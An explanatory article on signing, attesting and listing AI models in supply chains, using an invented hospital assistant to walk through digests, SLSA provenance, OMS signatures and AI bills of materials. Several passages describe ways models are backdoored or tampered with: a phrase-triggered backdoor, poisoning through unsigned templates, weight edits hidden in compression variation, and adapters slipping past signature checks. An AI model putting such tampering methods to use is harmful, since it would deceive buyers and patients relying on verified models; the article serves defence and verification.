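# Inheriting supply-chain attestations for AI models that change

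## Attestations, buyers and changing models

A supply-chain attestation is a signed statement by a named party that a particular object has a stated origin or property. Software publishers use attestations so that strangers can check where a file came from, and some publishers of AI models now do the same. The claimant is the party that makes and signs the statement. A relying party is anyone who acts on someone else's statement, most often a buyer. A relying party inherits an attestation by using it in place of its own check. Attestations are useful because they can be inherited, so that one careful check of a product can serve everyone who buys it. Inheritance is a problem for AI models because they change after the check. Developers update them, vendors fine-tune them (train them further on their own data), and hosting companies run them with different settings.

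Attestations are used for ordinary software, such as the free add-on packages that Python programmers download from a public store, the Python Package Index (PyPI). The snarky.ca blog post *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* uses one of these packages, a small library called "packaging", as an example. The attestation for version 26.0 identifies the file's publisher as an automated workflow, publish.yml, in the pypa/packaging repository on GitHub, a site where developers keep source code. A project that uses the library can record those details. If PyPI later lists a different publisher for the same file, or the attestation disappears, something bad may have happened.

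For this to work, the attestation has to identify one exact file, and a name is not precise enough. Claimants instead use a digest, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if any bit of the file changes. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing software builds, defines the object of an attestation as immutable and usually identified by its digest. The signature shows only who made the statement. SLSA also warns against confusing this with remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs measurements of what is running on it. The publisher details in the Python example are a simple case of provenance, a record of who made an object, how, and from what.

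Checking provenance can catch attacks. On 24 March 2026, a malicious version of litellm, a package for calling language models, appeared on PyPI with a file that ran every time Python started. FutureSearch (2026) found no matching release in the project's GitHub repository, so the attacker had apparently uploaded the package directly to PyPI. If a project normally publishes attestations, a file without one gives an installer a reason to stop. But PyPI (2025) reported that only 17% of uploads over the previous year included an attestation.

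A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a whole product's components and their relationships. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies abroad, compares it to a list of ingredients. The bill of materials for an application that uses the "packaging" library would list the library's version, producer and digest, alongside every other component. When someone reports a flaw in a component, the buyer searches the list. CISA wants a new bill of materials for every new version of the software, which is much harder for a product that changes daily than for one that ships four times a year.

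### Three kinds of claim, and whose word to accept

The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS Open, has applied these ideas to models. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sorts the claims that a party can sign into three categories:

- An integrity claim ties a model to a digest: this is the file, as attested by A.
- A provenance claim describes the making of the model: A attests that it came out of process P with inputs I.
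- A property claim attributes some quality to the model, such as a score on a benchmark or a pass in a test.

CoSAI notes that integrity and provenance claims are already common in software. It adds property claims because nobody can tell from a machine-learning system's files how the system will behave.

A relying party can check some of these claims much more fully than others. Anyone who holds the file can confirm an integrity claim by recomputing the digest. Fully confirming a provenance claim would mean repeating the process, and few buyers could repeat the training of a large model. Checking a property claim takes the model, the test material and people who know how to run the test. So buyers are least able to check the claims they care about most, and for those they rely almost entirely on the claimant. A signature guarantees that the signer put its name to a result that held when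 it signed, but CoSAI says it does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

CoSAI therefore recommends what it calls the claimant model, in which the relying party first looks at who is making the claim and decides whether to accept that party's word at all. It checks the signature only after that, and if the signature is valid, it believes the contents. If a claim later turns out to be false, it trusts that claimant less in future. The order matters because anybody can generate a key and sign a statement that a model is fit for clinical use, and the signature will be valid.

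The claimant model comes from work on public logs. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* gives the everyday example of a phone that installs an update because it trusts the manufacturer's claim to have made it. The phone can't confirm that claim itself, so if a thief steals the manufacturer's signing key, the phone will install the thief's update too, and nobody can tell from the signature alone. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* breaks the manufacturer's claim into smaller ones and assigns each to someone able to check it. The manufacturer's own security team checks that the update has the stated digest and that no two updates share a version number, while an outside security company analyses the update for malware. It is useful for AI buyers to break claims down in the same way, because "the model is approved" is too vague to check and usually covers several claims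 by several parties.

The claimants may also disagree. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) is an internet standard for public logs of signed statements. It allows several issuers to make conflicting statements about the same object, and leaves each relying party to choose whom it trusts. A public log makes an issuer's dishonesty hard to hide afterwards, but does not prevent it.

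### What sharing saves, and what it assumes

Attestations let buyers share assessments instead of each doing their own. Suppose 40 vendors each sell to the same 200 buyers. If every buyer assesses every vendor, that makes 40 × 200 = 8,000 assessments. If each vendor instead pays for one assessment that all the buyers accept, only 40 are needed. Each buyer must still check that each vendor's report is genuine, in date and about the product the buyer received, which makes 8,000 checks.

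If an assessment takes 60 hours of skilled work and an automated check takes one minute, separate assessments take 480,000 hours in total. Shared ones take 2,400 hours plus about 133 hours of checking, which is roughly 190 times less. The saving depends heavily on automatic checks. If each check took a person four hours, the total for shared assessments would rise to 34,400 hours and the saving would shrink to about fourteenfold. That would still be worthwhile, but the drop explains the insistence on machine-readable records. CISA similarly says that modern organisations use too much software to assess by hand.

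Sharing attestations is sound only if every buyer receives the object that the assessor examined. This condition is easy to overlook because ordinary software nearly always meets it. If the vendors ship something else, the 40 reports describe products that nobody bought, and the 8,000 checks confirm only that the reports are authentic. If each of the 40 vendors updates its product monthly and every update needs a fresh assessment, the number of shared assessments rises from 40 a year to 480. Updates therefore make sharing more attractive, since no single buyer could redo the work twelve times a year, but they also make the condition harder to meet.

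In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) divide the claim that a system has some property into two assertions. The first is that somebody evaluated a particular configuration and found the property there. The second is that the system a later user reaches under the same name is that configuration. In conventional security, a digest or fixed version number establishes the second assertion, so people rarely think about it. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim bound when a later party can establish which configuration it was about. An unbound claim may be true of some configuration, but the buyer can't find out which one.

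### Downloaded and hosted models

Whether a buyer can bind a claim depends first on whether it has the model's files. A buyer that downloads a model can compute the files' digest and compare it with the attested one. A buyer that uses a hosted model sends requests and receives answers, while the provider keeps the files. The answers depend on the served configuration, which consists of the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the system prompt, filters, tools, settings, software and hardware around them. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that providers change these layers on their own schedules, often without changing the model's name. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o kept its name through an April 2025 update that made it unusually agreeable, and through the reversal of that update within four days.

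The same layers can change in both cases. The buyer's view of them differs.

| What can change | Downloaded model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new file has a new digest, which the buyer can compute | The provider can replace them behind the same name |
| Adapters (small files of extra weights that adjust a base model) | Each has its own digest, and the buyer must remember to check it | The buyer cannot see whether the provider uses one |
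| Compression (storing each weight in fewer bits) | Every compressed copy is a different file with a different digest | A host may serve a compressed copy as the original |
| System prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) | Whoever runs the model can read it and record it | Provider and vendor may each add one |
| Filters that block some requests or answers | They run on the buyer's side, if at all | The provider can retune them at any time |
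| Serving software and hardware | The buyer or its vendor chooses them | The provider chooses them and may vary them by region or customer |

Providers try out changes on some users first, and they may run different versions in different countries. Two buyers using the same model name at the same time may therefore get different configurations, so a shared assessment can be wrong for one of them even before the provider updates the model for everyone.

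Holding the files helps a buyer a great deal, but the developer's signature may not cover them. People who run models on their own machines mostly run compressed copies, often made by a third party, and the developer signs the original. The copy depends on much besides the original weights: the compression recipe, the sample data used to tune it, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), the template that formats a conversation, and the settings of the software that made it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular compressed format on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Of the 198 that contained a usable file, none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the copy exactly from the record. This finding is about what publishers disclose. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details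 themselves, they rebuilt 7 of 8 files from four repositories bit for bit, so the information exists and publishers could record it.

Under CoSAI's rule, anyone who alters a model, by fine-tuning, compression or any other technique, must sign the result afresh. The old signature can't cover the new file because the digest no longer matches. Claims about the model's properties are harder to handle, because a test score has no digest of its own that would stop matching, and it is very easy to carry the score over from the original to the altered copy without noticing. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list the replacement of an open model with a malicious one and training on poisoned data among the supply-chain risks, and report that attackers have already exploited some of the weaknesses.

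### A hospital and its assistant

In an invented example, a hospital group buys an assistant that reads a patient's notes and writes a summary for the next doctor. The software vendor sells two editions. The hosted edition sends the notes to a large model that an outside provider runs, under a model name that includes a date. The local edition runs on the hospital's own servers. For this edition, the vendor took a downloadable model from its developer, fine-tuned it on sample notes, and compressed it to fit the hospital's machines. The hospital group wants the hosted edition for its main sites and the local one for a psychiatric unit whose notes may not leave the building.

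Before the hospital signs, the vendor hands over a folder of evidence. All of it is invented:

- a signed record from the developer of the downloadable model, with the digests of the original weight files;
- a signed record from the vendor, with the digest of the fine-tuned and compressed file, the base model it started from and a description of the training data;
- a bill of materials for each edition;
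- an independent auditor's report on the vendor's security controls over the past year;
- a testing laboratory's signed report, dated March, that the hosted edition left out an allergy or a current medicine in 3 of 500 test summaries;
- the provider's published safety evaluation of the hosted model, under its dated name.

The vendor relied on the developer's record when it downloaded the base model, then became a claimant itself when it signed its own version. The hospital therefore has five parties to consider: the developer, vendor, auditor, laboratory and provider. It may reasonably accept the auditor's word on access controls without accepting the vendor's word on training data.

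The two bills of materials differ in one field, the model's digest. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in its voluntary guidance on bills of materials for AI, asks for each model's name, version, producer, digest and lineage (the models it derives from). The vendor can fill in all of these for the local edition. It has never held the weights for the hosted edition, so it has written "unknown" for that digest, as CISA tells people writing bills of materials to do when they have no access to the file.

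The hospital can compute the digest of the local edition's weights on its own server and compare it with the vendor's signed record in a few minutes. A match would show that it has the vendor's file, but very little about how well that model summarises notes, because the laboratory tested only the hosted edition, which runs on a different model. For the hosted edition, the hospital has a test result that bears directly on patient safety but no file to check. If the hospital goes live with the hosted edition in June, the 3 in 500 result is useful only if the provider still serves the model the laboratory tested in March, with the same vendor prompt and provider filters.

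## Checking a signed record against a model file

In the invented example, checking the hosted edition would take proof of what a remote server runs. For the local edition, the hospital could compute the file's digest on installation day, then recompute it every month and compare the two. That would catch later tampering, but as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, a stored digest can't establish that the file was the right one to begin with. For that, the hospital needs a digest from somebody who knows what the file should be, and a signature that shows who supplied it.

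In the order CoSAI gives, the buyer checks the signer's identity against its own policy, then the signature and the digests, and only then any further claims.

### The files and the signed statement

The hospital has to collect the model files, their signature file, and something that identifies the signer. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, written for users of the chip maker's model catalogue, NGC, gives an example. The user looks up which version of the model their software uses, downloads that version, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, and runs one command. The lookup matters because the software package in the example has the tag "latest", which can point to different contents over time, while a signature belongs to one version. The certificate and the model both come from NVIDIA's servers, so anyone who controlled those servers could replace the model, signature and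 certificate together. A careful buyer therefore gets the certificate once by another route and keeps it.

NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which the Open Source Security Foundation published in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its core as a list of every file in the release, including weights, settings and tokenizer, with each file's digest and a single signature over the whole list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. Signing each file separately would be weaker because users could then mix validly signed files that may not work together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains.

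The signature file contains a statement in a format from in-toto, an open framework for signed claims about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature, and a bundle holds the envelope and whatever the buyer needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives the statement four fields: its own type, the subject (the objects the claim is about), the predicate type (the kind of claim) and the predicate (the claim itself).

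The table shows the vendor's statement about the hospital's local edition. Everything in it is invented.

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type | in-toto statement, version 1 | Lets software parse the rest |
| Subject: name | ward-summary-local-4bit | A label for people |
| Subject: digest | SHA-256, 9f2c…41d7 | Fixes which file the claim is about |
| Predicate type | SLSA build provenance, version 1 | Announces a claim about how the vendor made the file |
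| Predicate: build type | Fine-tune, then compress to 4 bits | Names the process |
| Predicate: external parameters | Training recipe 12, compression preset B | Records what the vendor's staff chose |
| Predicate: resolved dependencies | Digests of the base model's four weight files and of an archive of 18,000 sample notes | Lists the inputs |
| Predicate: run details | Vendor's build service, run 3071, 11 February | Names the machine service that did the work |

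A subject's name is optional, and in-toto matches subjects purely by digest, so renaming the file doesn't affect the match. A statement can give digests from several algorithms, and one matching digest is enough. Attackers can construct two different files with the same digest under some old algorithms, so the hospital's policy should list the algorithms it accepts.

### The signer

The hospital's policy lists whose signature it accepts for which claim. In the invented example, it accepts the developer's signature for the original weights and the vendor's for the fine-tuned file. The hospital now has to check that the signature on the vendor's statement is really the vendor's.

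In the traditional method, the vendor keeps a secret signing key for years and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. This method is simple and works without an internet connection, but the vendor's key could be stolen at any time while it is in use.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign a model with Sigstore, an open-source signing system that avoids long-lived keys. The developer, or the automated job that trains the model, logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate tied to that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the publisher ships proof of the log entry with the model. The buyer can check the signature long after the certificate expires, because the dated log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

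The buyer has to give the checking software two values, the identity it expects and the provider that vouches for that identity. For Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* specifies an IBM account and IBM's login service. A buyer that checked only the account name might accept a token from an unrelated login service that had issued the same name.

The log also protects publishers who check it. If a thief signs a model with the vendor's login, an entry appears under the vendor's name. Sigstore's documentation for its signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), advises signers to watch for such entries.

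Short-lived certificates can fail too. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports a Sigstore flaw that could turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study, one participant doubted that the public Sigstore service could handle the number of signatures a large company needs, and others wanted to sign and verify offline. Working offline would also matter to the hospital if its psychiatric unit keeps its server off the internet. OMS also accepts ordinary keys and certificates. If the vendor signs with one of those, the hospital should ask how it would hear about a stolen key.

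### Recomputing and comparing the digests

Next, the hospital's server reads the whole file and computes its digest. For large models, CoSAI recommends computing a separate digest for each file, so the work can run in parallel, and splitting extremely large files into portions.

The comparison must cover the whole signed list. *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects*, a note attached to a change in the signing tool's code, warns about software that checks files one at a time, and only for whether each digest appears somewhere on the list. Such software can miss a deleted file, a renamed file, or two files that have swapped names. When Red Hat signed a copy of an IBM Granite model, deleted the configuration file and ran the check again, verification correctly failed.

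A correct comparison still covers only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights or the packaged program but leave out templates and metadata, which people often edit afterwards. The attack it presents works through those unsigned files. Signing and checking the entire release would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do that. The hospital's compressed format packs the tokenizer and the conversation template into the same file as the weights, so one digest covers all three. The vendor's system prompt is in a separate file, so the hospital should ask the vendor to sign that as well.

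CoSAI advises checking right after download and again just before loading the model into memory. An attacker can exploit a gap between the check and the load. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports a flaw of this kind, since fixed, in a popular model-loading library. An attacker who changed a model's configuration within a window of about 0.3 seconds could run code on the user's machine.

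### Provenance and the SLSA build levels

If the signer is acceptable and the digest matches, the hospital knows that the vendor made the claims in the predicate about exactly this file. How far the hospital can trust those claims depends on how hard it would have been to fake the record. SLSA grades this difficulty in build levels, which *Build* defines as follows in version 1.2, the current specification.

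| Build level | What the producer must do | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | Publish provenance, which may be unsigned and incomplete | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong source |
| L2 | Build on a hosted platform that generates and signs the provenance itself | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | Build on a hardened platform that isolates runs from one another and keeps the signing secret away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

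L1 provenance is trivial to forge. L2 would have helped against the attack on Codecov, a code-testing company, in which an intruder used leaked credentials to upload a modified file, because the file's provenance would not have matched the expected process. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruder altered the build platform itself, and only the stronger controls of the higher levels address that. (The predicate type still reads "version 1" under specification 1.2, as VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* notes, so a buyer shouldn't reject it as out of date.)

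Suppose the hospital asks about the vendor's build service and learns that it signs each record automatically, but that the training script runs on the same machine as the signing secret and can read it. The service then meets L2 at best, and an engineer at the vendor could write a script that signs a false list of training data.

An SLSA level applies to one build and deliberately excludes the object's dependencies, so the vendor could reach L3 for fine-tuning a base model that has no provenance. The levels also don't protect against a producer that intends to make something malicious. Both limits matter to buyers of models because most of a fine-tuned model's behaviour comes from a base that somebody else trained.

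Training a model is fairly similar to a software build. It has inputs (datasets, code, a software framework and perhaps a starting model), a process and an output. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, find that the supply-chain risks are mostly the same as for software. The Sigstore project has a separate tool that generates SLSA provenance for models on GitHub's or Google's build services. A platform can record a training run and sign the record, as it can for a software build.

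Repeating the training run is the hard part. Liu and Tsai note that independent rebuilds now reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a large Linux distribution, bit for bit. Training runs can rarely be reproduced this exactly. The many processors involved add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which changes the rounding slightly, and the differences accumulate over millions of steps. A second run with the same code and data therefore gives different weights, and a buyer can't tell by comparing digests whether the difference comes from rounding or dishonesty. Liu and Tsai had the same problem with a much smaller calculation, the sample statistics that guide the compression of a model. When they recomputed the statistics from the same model and text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet using the recomputed statistics changed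 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the compressed file.

SLSA allows a producer to generate L2 provenance from a later rebuild instead of the original run. For training, a rebuild is effectively not an option, so the buyer has to trust the platform that recorded the original run. The list of inputs may also be incomplete. According to *package v1*, the documentation of a software library for these records, completeness is only best effort even at L3. A missing entry may be a small helper program in ordinary software, but for a model it could be a whole dataset.

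Cisco has released a toolkit for assessing whether two models share an origin. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), it first compares the models' designs and then, if those leave doubt, looks for patterns in the weights that survive fine-tuning. The hospital could use such a tool to test the vendor's claim about which base model it started from, without rerunning anything, but would learn nothing about the 18,000 sample notes. Meiklejohn and colleagues explore how publishers could use Sigstore to prove properties of their datasets as well as to sign their models, which would begin to cover the notes.

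### One altered weight

Digests reliably detect even a small change to a model file. If somebody changes one of the 8 billion weights in the hospital's file, the new digest will look nothing like the old one, so the comparison will fail and the hospital will refuse to load the file.

A failed check does not show how serious the change was, because a faulty disk and a planted backdoor produce the same result. Liu and Tsai compressed one model under two compiler settings and got files with different bytes. The files' scores on a standard measure of text prediction differed by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. A buyer that finds a mismatch should therefore fetch a fresh copy and check again before accusing anyone.

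### A compressed copy

A compressed copy is a new object that needs its own attestation, and the hospital has one because the vendor signed its own file. That signature proves who made the copy but does not prove that the vendor compressed the original faithfully. To check faithfulness, somebody has to repeat the compression from the original weights and compare the results. Unlike training, this is feasible. Liu and Tsai found that the same program on the same machine gives the same bytes every time, and that the obstacles across machines are few and specific:

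- Publishers name a compression preset but often use their own variation of it, which treats some blocks of weights differently. For one small model, Liu and Tsai could rebuild none of the 23 published compressed versions from the named preset, and all 23 once they had the exact recipe.
- Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds differently. With merging switched off, two different kinds of processor produced identical files for every compression type tested in one release of the software.
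- The sample statistics must come from the publisher, with their digest, since a recomputed version will not match.

A verifier should accept a rebuild only if it matches exactly, because honest copies differ a little and an attacker can hide changes within that variation. In Liu and Tsai's tests, scattered tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights blended into the honest variation, and that share grows as the verifier allows for more kinds of machine. For the hospital's file, 0.2% is 16 million weights. Their statistics completely missed a targeted edit to the part of the model that represents words. Even an exact match does not protect against original weights that somebody has prepared so that honest compression makes them harmful.

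This suggests a change to the vendor's invented statement, which treats fine-tuning and compression as one build. The vendor could instead sign one statement for the full-size fine-tuned weights and another for the compression. The hospital would still have to take the vendor's word for the fine-tuning, but it, or a specialist it hired, could repeat the compression and compare the results.

### An adapter beside an untouched base model

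Two months after the hospital goes live (also invented), the vendor sends the psychiatric unit a small adapter that improves the handling of psychiatric abbreviations. Staff put it in its own folder, and the software applies it when the model starts. The assistant now writes different summaries, but the base file hasn't changed. Its digest matches, the vendor's signature verifies, and every claim in the original statement is still true of that file.

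A small file can do this because of how the usual kind of adapter works. Take one block of the base model's weights, a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. The adapter supplies two thin grids, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the software runs the model with

W′ = W + BA

in place of W. B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W, yet their product can shift every one of the 16.8 million weights. A signature on W can't cover W′, which may never exist as a file.

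The signing tool detects some of these cases. IBM tells users to check that no files have been added to the model's folder before they verify it, so an adapter placed there should make verification fail. But Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option to ignore unsigned files. With that option on, verification passes despite the added adapter. An adapter in another folder goes undetected either way.

The vendor should attest the base model and adapter together, in a predicate that lists both digests and how strongly the software applies the adapter. Adding the adapter to the vendor's statement as a second subject wouldn't be enough, because in-toto treats each subject as a separate object. Software that finds the base's digest on the list may then accept the base with any adapter or none. The hospital should have the server record the digest of everything it loads at start-up, including the system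 prompt, and compare that set with the set the hospital approved.

### Allow, quarantine or block

A buyer with many models can't do all this by hand. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a promotion gate, an automatic checkpoint that every model must pass before it enters a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate takes in the model and its signed claims. Some concern training, such as the data, code and settings, and others concern release, such as the file format, scan results, and the network and file access that the model will need. It then works through a sequence:

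1. Check the file format, and refuse formats that can run code during loading.
2. Verify signatures and provenance where they exist.
3. Scan the files for malicious code.
4. Take in evidence from a trial run in a sealed-off environment, if the organisation has tools for that.

The gate allows the model, quarantines it for a person to examine, or blocks it, and records the reasons in every case. In Tan and colleagues' walkthrough, a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run code while loading. The gate quarantines it and records what is missing. If a trial run then shows high-risk behaviour, such as unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

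Quarantine is the useful part of this design because missing signatures are much more common than bad ones. In the hypothetical hospital, a gate would block the file with the altered weight, allow the vendor's compressed copy, and quarantine a compressed copy from an unknown third party. It would also quarantine the base model with an unlisted adapter if the gate compared whole sets of files.

Tan and colleagues propose an evaluation but report no results. They plan to measure how much the gate slows work, how often it stops harmless models, and how many attack steps it covers. They count a step as covered if at least one policy fires, so a gate that quarantined every model would get a perfect coverage score. The score is therefore only useful alongside the number of harmless models stopped. They also accept that the gate can't reliably detect subtle backdoors. Narrower tools already exist.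 Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a component that checks model signatures inside Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across groups of servers.

### Who signs models

How often a gate quarantines models depends on how many publishers sign them. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes the company as the first major model hub to offer this. Version 1.0 of the signing tool followed in April 2025 and the OMS format in June. IBM signs Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF describes a prototype with Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, that signs models automatically during upload.

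A buyer should check what each of these signatures attests. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, and its catalogue includes models that others trained, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on that model shows that NVIDIA published the files, but it is not a statement by Meta about how Meta trained the model. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between.

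Automatic signing at upload has a similar limit, which software registries have already run into. A registry's signature shows that the download matches the upload. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a release pushed with a stolen login gets the same signature as a genuine one. Build provenance is harder to fake because it identifies the source repository and the workflow that built the file.

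Hugging Face, the largest hub, is well behind NVIDIA's catalogue in signing models. In April 2026, Help Net Security reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models and that many open repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance about a model's origin, training data or modification history. A publisher there can also falsify a model's written description, for example by presenting a modified copy of another model as original work. A hospital that chose its own model from such a hub would often find no signature to check. It would have to record the digest itself on the day of download, test the model as one from an unknown source, and start its own evidence with that digest.

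## Reading the bill of materials of an AI system

The hospital has now checked that the local edition's file is the one the vendor signed. The hospital's bills of materials become useful later, when somebody reports a flaw in a component and the hospital has to find the products that contain it. CISA says organisations with such lists respond significantly faster than those without. In AI systems the flawed component may be a base model, which is harder to search for than a software library.

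### Finding a flawed base model

Suppose that in September, still in the invented example, a researcher announces a backdoor in the model that the vendor fine-tuned for the local edition. Call that model Larkspur 8B. If a certain phrase appears in a note, the model ignores everything after it. The announcement gives the model's name, the affected version and the digests of its four weight files. The hospital group owns 25 products that contain a model and has a bill of materials for each. It searches them in four steps:

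1. It searches for the four digests and finds nothing. Fine-tuning and compression produced a new file with a new digest, so none of the products contains the original files.
2. It searches the fields that record each model's parent, meaning the model it was made from. The vendor listed Larkspur 8B there, so this search finds the local edition.
3. It looks up the parents of the parents. Another company made its discharge-letter tool from a university's medical model, and the university made that model from Larkspur 8B. The hospital finds this out only because the university publishes its own bill of materials.
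4. It picks out every product whose parent field is empty or marked unknown. There are seven, including the hosted edition.

The hospital has two products that contain the flawed model, 16 that don't, and seven it has to ask about. CISA wants lists to be complete enough that a buyer can rule out a flaw when the affected component isn't listed. The hospital can do that for the 16 products, but a search tool that treated an unknown parent as "no match" would wrongly clear the other seven too.

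A match doesn't prove that the product is dangerous either. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which backdoors planted in Qwen and Llama models survived fine-tuning, so the vendor needs to test its own version. But a flaw in the file format disappears if the vendor saved its model in a safer format. CISA suggests reading the bill of materials alongside security advisories, in which a producer can state whether a flaw affects its product.

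Without such a search, a warning about a model tends not to reach the models built from it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. Publishers had used 136 of them as the base for 419 other models, including 32 variants of medalpaca-7b. The paper's main example is a popular text classifier that can run malicious code when loaded. Only four of its 24 variants had moved to a safer file format, and most had never gone through a security scan. The true numbers are probably higher, because the study could only trace variants whose publishers had declared the parent model.

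### The G7 minimum elements

Searches like this work only if vendors record the same things. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, that a bill of materials for AI should include in addition to the usual ones for software.

| Cluster | Elements | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill itself: its author, version, date and signature, and how components relate |
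| System level properties | 9 | The whole product: components, producer, version, last update, data flows, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model: name, version, date, producer, digest, description, training, licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset: origin, content, digest, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs to run |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certificates, policy, links to known flaws |
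| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The versions and the update date matter more than other elements when a model changes. The model and the system have separate versions, which is useful because either can change alone. If the vendor rewrites its system prompt, the system version should change and the model version should stay the same. The vendor also records the date of the system's latest update, and the G7 document counts a new model as an update. For the hosted edition, the vendor can keep that date correct only if the provider tells it about changes.

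The model timestamp is ambiguous because it records the model's most recent update, but the document also lets the author enter the official release date instead. If a provider released a model in January and altered it in May, either date would be acceptable, so the hospital should ask which one the timestamp gives.

Lineage has no element of its own and belongs in the model description, along with the model's capabilities and limitations, where a search tool may struggle to find it. The metadata cluster does include a relationship for recording that one component is "largely derived from" another, which software can follow much more easily. Training properties cover fine-tuning and continual learning (training that continues after release), but the suggested entry is a link to documentation, and the linked page can change.

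Under security compliance, a producer lists the standards it meets and the certificates it holds. The producer doesn't have to state which version of the system the auditor examined, or when, so a certificate from March can stay on the list through every later update.

Like CISA, the G7 document instructs authors who don't have the model file to enter "unknown" for its digest. Vendors whose products rely on somebody else's hosted model normally don't have the file, so the field can't show whether the model has changed. If the provider replaced the weights in July, the vendor's June and August bills would both list the digest as "unknown".

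CISA's general guidance of July 2026, which has 17 data fields for all kinds of software, asks authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. The vendor truthfully writes "unknown" for the hosted model's digest. The provider has the file, so if it left the digest out of its own bill, it would have to say it was withholding it. The hospital can therefore tell that it should press the provider for the digest.

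The two documents also define relationships differently. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another needs to operate. A fine-tuned model runs without its base model because its own file contains all the weights. A vendor that followed only CISA's general guidance could therefore reasonably leave out Larkspur 8B, and the hospital's search in September would miss the local edition. The G7 wording covers derived models, so the hospital should ask for a bill that follows both documents.

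### Recording a model and its parent

CISA names two widely used formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX. OWASP, a software-security foundation, maintains CycloneDX, and the Linux Foundation hosts SPDX. Both formats can describe models and datasets as well as software. The table uses invented contents to show how the vendor could enter the local edition's fine-tuned model in each format.

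| Information | CycloneDX field | SPDX 3 field | Vendor's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of component | type: machine-learning-model | AIPackage | Language model |
| Name and version | name, version | name, packageVersion | ward-summary-local-4bit, 1.0 |
| Digest | hashes | verifiedUsing | SHA-256, 9f2c…41d7 |
| Licence | licenses | hasDeclaredLicense | Vendor's licence, with Larkspur's terms attached |
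| Parent | pedigree, under ancestors | descendantOf | Larkspur 8B, with the digests of its four weight files |
| Training data | modelCard, under datasets | trainedOn | Archive of 18,000 sample notes |

In CycloneDX, the parent model is listed inside the model's own entry, while in SPDX it has a separate entry and a relationship record connects the two. The information is much the same, but search software has to look in different places. Including the parent's digests is worthwhile because two publishers could both have a model called "Larkspur 8B".

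Some models don't fit this pattern well. A developer can merge the weights of several models, or distill a larger model by training a small one to imitate it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that in-toto and SLSA represent repeatable steps with a single parent, while merging and distillation can have several inputs and give different results each time. It also finds that AI bills of materials describe individual models and datasets but don't connect them into a full family tree.

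### What a parent link passes on

A parent link shows the hospital the model's ancestry, which stays true however the vendor later changes the model. It also shows which base model's licence to read, because those terms can bind anyone who distributes a modified copy.

A model doesn't inherit its parent's test results. Suppose Larkspur's developer had reported that the model left out a medicine in 1 of 500 summaries. That result would describe the original weights, which the vendor then changed by fine-tuning and compression. The local edition could do better or worse, and nobody would know until somebody tested it. The hospital shouldn't skip testing because the original scored well, but it should treat a flaw in the original as a good reason to test, even though the local edition may not share it.

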